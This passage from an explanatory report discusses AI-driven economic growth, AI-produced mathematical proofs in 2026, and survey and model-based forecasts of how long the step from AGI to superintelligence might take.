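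Hanson's earlier model, from 2001, gives a more modest figure. Erdil and Besiroglu report that machines in this model first take the jobs in which they have the greatest advantage over people, and eventually do most jobs. Growth rises from 4.3% a year to around 40%, about the rate at which computing capacity improved. Over 15 years, an economy growing at 4.3% a year almost doubles, while one growing at 40% becomes about 156 times as large.

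Genewein and colleagues describe a version that needs no AGI, which they call "cognitive industrialization". If the cost of running a given AI task falls fourfold each year, a task that uses $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then buy cognitive work that only the richest companies can afford now. The work would become a standard commodity, as cloth and steel did in the Industrial Revolution, and buyers could easily switch suppliers.

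Costs might fall more slowly for the work that matters most. In cyber-security, cheaper AI lets both attackers and defenders do more, so both may spend the savings on more AI. Hardware is another constraint. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that the world's computers could run at most about 100 million AI workers if each needed as much computation as a human brain. That is a small fraction of the human workforce, though there are many more chips now.

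A boom of this kind could happen too fast for people to control. If the economy doubled every two years, industries would be replaced before legislators could regulate them. The boom would be less unpredictable in Vinge's sense, because the minds behind it would be no smarter than people. Whether cheap AGI could cause a singularity therefore depends partly on whether a singularity requires only that people lose control, or also that the change be beyond human understanding.

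Superintelligence is not the only possible trigger of a singularity, unless the term covers any sufficiently large and fast population of AGIs. Billions of cooperating AGIs might together count as a superintelligence, but the term would then only be a name for a very large workforce.

### Superhuman mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the best current example of what changes when AI becomes superhuman in a narrow field. Naam expects AI to become superintelligent first in fields where computers can check the answers and work doesn't have to wait for physical processes, and thinks this is already happening in the most formal parts of mathematics.

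The best-known claim concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an unreleased model had produced a proof. Naam describes it as resolving the existence and smoothness problem, while Genewein and colleagues describe it more narrowly, as a proof of such a breakdown when an external force acts on the fluid. The descriptions may be compatible, since one version of the official problem allows a smooth force.

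OpenAI followed this in October with 722 manuscripts from the same model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

These results have been verified to different degrees. A Lean check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches its description. Genewein and colleagues also mention a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the advantage of quantum computers. They call two AI-generated refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis only "candidate" refutations. Under that hypothesis, certain problems need exponentially growing time. A correct refutation would weaken one of the assumed limits on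 computation, though it might not help with practical problems. Genewein and colleagues do not report whether outside mathematicians have checked the Navier–Stokes proof, so it is safer to treat it as a claim than as a settled result.

Even if all of it is correct, little outside mathematics has changed so far. Engineers already design aircraft with approximate solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, and a proof that some flows break down does not help them design a better wing. Chan and colleagues note that AI could be superhuman in mathematics long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

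This is only weak evidence that a superintelligence would change the world slowly. The results are very recent, and people have often taken decades to find a use for even important theorems. A superintelligence could also look for uses itself, build prototypes and raise money, which a system that only proves theorems cannot do. A better test would be how long an AI discovery with obvious practical value, such as a cheaper battery or an effective drug, took to reach most of the people who wanted it.

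## How long the step from AGI to superintelligence is expected to take

The interval between AGI and superintelligence determines how long people would have to prepare for superintelligence after AGI arrives. Most AI forecasts stop at the date of AGI, and the few that go further give intervals from months to decades. These estimates differ partly because forecasters disagree about AI research and partly because they define the start and end of the interval differently.

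### Takeoff speed

"Takeoff speed" is the usual name for how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. People generally call a takeoff of months fast and one of many years slow, but they disagree on when it begins. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) uses "takeoff" for the period from "something like AGI or full coding automation" to vastly superhuman AI. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a July interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, use it for a single event, the full automation of AI R&D. His median date for that event is the end of 2028.

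Suppose AI matches the median human at most tasks in 2027, takes over all coding in 2029, matches the top experts in every field in 2030 and becomes superintelligent in 2031. The step from AGI to superintelligence then takes four years under DeepMind's definition of AGI, which is met in 2027, two years counting from automated coding, and one year counting from expert-level AI. If a superintelligence has to outperform large organisations and not just individual experts, it might arrive well after 2031.

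### Interviews with AI researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviewers asked how AI would change AI R&D, whether the process could feed back on itself, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, and what risks and remedies the researchers saw. The study is evidence about the mechanism behind a fast takeoff but not about its length, because the interviewers did not ask how long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence.

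| View or theme | Researchers, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research is among the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 |
| AI will progress from coding help to doing research by itself | 17 |
| Technical constraints are a reason to doubt explosive growth | 16 |
| Having research ideas is a different ability from carrying them out | 15 |
| Computing power could be a limit | 11 |
| Data could be a limit | 5 |
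| AI cannot recursively improve itself | 2 |

The two counts add up to 36, so at least 11 people both rated the risk as urgent and expressed doubts about explosive growth. Worrying about automated AI research therefore doesn't require confidence in a fast takeoff. Many of the researchers feared that AI would outpace regulation and human understanding, which could happen even if progress were only somewhat faster than now.

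Views differed most between companies and universities. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. One former company researcher said people inside the companies had seen earlier objections to AI progress proved wrong. A professor said academic culture treats a lack of criticism as a lack of knowledge. Some participants pointed out that researchers who see such a path tend to leave universities for the companies, and that the companies need to impress investors. Agreement among company researchers is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who reached their views independently.

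Secrecy would also affect how much warning the public gets. If a takeoff lasted two years and a company kept its AGI to itself for the first, everyone else would have one year to prepare. According to the study's abstract, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies and governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for internal use. But in the results section, only 20 gave a clear answer about whether companies would keep AI research models internal, and half of them expected this.

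None of these counts reliably estimates what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. A single researcher identified the themes in the transcripts, and Claude classified the answers for some comparisons between groups.

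### Surveys that ask about the interval

Larger surveys have included direct questions about the interval. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups with an interest in AI, including the 100 most-cited authors in the field, and received 170 replies. They asked how likely it was that, once machines could match a typical human in most professions, they would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty years. In 2022, AI Impacts put a similar question to researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, but asked about machines vastly better than humans at all professions. The table gives the median answers.

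| Respondents | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups | 10% | 75% |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors | 5% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 10% | 60% |

On these figures, a takeoff of less than two years is possible but unlikely, and one of several decades is quite plausible. About half of the most-cited authors expected the step to take less than thirty years, and the rest expected it to take longer or never happen. But only 29 of them replied, and all these answers predate the systems that now write most of the code at AI companies.

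In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents about an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. A little over half gave the argument at least roughly even odds of being broadly correct. This is in some tension with the 2022 answers, since such an acceleration would probably shorten the wait for superintelligence greatly.

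Small changes in the wording of a survey question can greatly change the forecasts. The AI Futures Project notes that the 2023 survey produced a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. Machines that outperform humans at every task should be able to do nearly all the work in every occupation, yet the dates are 69 years apart. If wording affects respondents' estimates of a single date this much, their estimates of the interval between two dates deserve little confidence.

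The forecasting platform Metaculus has asked its users how many months will separate AGI from superintelligence. Such platforms normally reward accurate predictions, but nobody can score these predictions until both systems exist.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed forecasts of the interval. They cover the step from an automated coder to superintelligence. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it.

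In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 30% chance that this step would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three years. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he put the median at two years. He also gave about a 20% chance that it would take ten years or more, so his range alone covers much of the disagreement in the field.

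Subtracting one median date from another does not give the median interval. In the interview, Lifland's median dates for an automated coder and for AI that matches the top experts in virtually every field were three years apart, but his median for the interval was about 1.25 years. To see why, suppose an automated coder will arrive in 2, 4 or 12 years, each equally likely, and expert-level AI will then take another 1, 2 or 6 years. The median wait for the coder is 4 years and the median interval is 2 years, but the nine possible totals have a median of 8 years, so the median dates are 4 years apart, twice the median interval. The possibility of long delays at either stage pushes back the median date for expert-level AI much more than it affects the median interval.

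In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier. The table's April figures for expert-level AI are the January figures minus the update's shift of about a year and a half.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median before the update | Median in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Expert-level AI | End of 2030 | About mid-2029 |
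| Lifland | Automated coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| Lifland | Expert-level AI | Start of 2035 | About mid-2033 |

Both milestones moved by similar amounts, so the forecasters changed their estimate of when takeoff would start much more than their estimate of how long it would last. They did so mainly because METR's time horizons had grown faster than they expected and coding agents had become much more useful. Both developments happened with people still in charge, so they provide little evidence about what happens once AI does the research.

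In a later update in 2026, the AI Futures Project changed its takeoff model to simulate the training run that a company needs before it can benefit from a software improvement. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely, for much the same reason that Ord stresses generation time. Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research judgement improves, which makes fast takeoffs more likely.

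The update also states that the forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so they do not predict what governments and companies will choose to do. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published as a recommendation, the United States and China agree to pause at expert-level AI in the mid-2030s, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. In that scenario, it would have arrived in 2030 without government action. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the group gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance. The surveys did not tell respondents to leave out government and company decisions, which may explain some of their longer intervals.

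### Three forecasts and their assumptions

*AI 2027* describes a takeoff of less than a year. Its forecasters first estimated how long people alone would need to move between milestones, then divided by how much AI would speed up the work. In the podcast, Lifland gave a rough example from memory in which people would need three years, AI makes them five times as fast, and the step takes about seven months. He called the human-only times the method's biggest weakness because it is hard to know how to estimate them. The forecast assumed a fixed stock of chips, full automation of software research and strong returns. Each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

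Lifland's median of two years reflects a newer model with weaker returns. The AI Futures Project expects most of the gains in a fast takeoff to come from better research judgement, since faster coding soon leaves AI waiting for experiments. For example, a tenfold gain in software efficiency might improve AI's judgement enough to double the value of its research. Progress would then accelerate if each further tenfold gain required less than a doubling of all the research done so far, and fade if it required more. With the median settings, better judgement alone is not enough, and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get shorter.

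Unlike the older forecast, the newer model lets computing power grow, which can bring AI to superintelligence even after the software loop has faded. But Lifland expects that growth to slow considerably in the 2030s if nobody has built AGI by then, so it might contribute less to a later takeoff. The model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He raised the chance of a takeoff within three years from the model's 43% to 60%, mainly to account for these omissions.

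Naam is more pessimistic about returns, since he thinks the feedback loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. He doesn't forecast the interval, but if he is right, superintelligence would have to come from continued growth in computing power, human research or a conceptual breakthrough. Even then, it may not take many decades. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog and is agnostic about its conclusion, expects AI to be strongly superhuman in most or all respects soon, with or without an intelligence explosion.

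Differences in these assumptions about returns can alone change the estimate from months to decades. The table assumes that the first doubling of research speed takes six months. It gives the total time for different numbers of doublings, using the ratio from *AI 2027*, a constant pace, and the newer model's median for judgement alone.

| Doublings needed | Each takes 0.7 times as long as the last | Each takes the same time | Each takes 1.2 times as long as the last |
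|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 years | 2.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 10 | 1.6 years | 5 years | 13 years |
| 20 | 1.7 years | 10 years | 93 years |

The distance from AGI to superintelligence matters a great deal if each doubling takes longer than the last, but hardly at all if each is shorter, because the later doublings then take almost no time. Disagreement about how to define superintelligence therefore matters much more to people who expect a slow takeoff than to those who expect a fast one. The right-hand column leaves out growing computing power and better coding, which make takeoff faster in the full version of the newer model, so it is not that model's own forecast.

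Complex models' forecasts can also depend heavily on parameters that nobody has measured. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters, and that changing one of them could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and makes deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI R&D is late 2032, and in most simulations research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. METR therefore suspects that current trends would lead to extremely powerful AI even without the fully automated coding and superhuman judgement that drive the faster forecasts. The model does not estimate when such AI would become superintelligent.

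### What evidence could narrow the range

No AI has yet gone from general human-level ability to superintelligence, so forecasters have no past case to check their models against. Chess and Go programs went from beginner level to better than the best human players, but they did not do the research that improved them.

In its later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*. This comparison is a fair test of the scenario's early chapters, though Naam's comparison with OpenAI's research tasks gives a much less favourable result. But it can't test the takeoff, which hasn't happened. A forecaster could predict the growth of coding ability accurately and still be wrong about whether AI research by AI speeds up or fades.

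An informed forecaster's views can shift by decades, as Kokotajlo's have. His median date for AGI was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by the end of that year. It fell to 2027 in 2022 and had returned to the end of 2030 by January 2026. He has said he trusts the group's model less on takeoff speed than on dates. In December 2025 he expected the next year to bring little evidence about takeoff, and thought disputes over how to model it mattered more than better parameter values.

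The rate at which AI's research judgement improves, which Lifland considers the most important influence on a fast takeoff, may be measurable before takeoff starts. He said in the podcast that essentially nobody had studied it publicly. The later AI Futures Project update cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research judgement on tasks with checkable answers. One result does not give a rate of improvement, but repeating the test on successive models could, if the tasks stay hard enough to distinguish between systems better than the experts.
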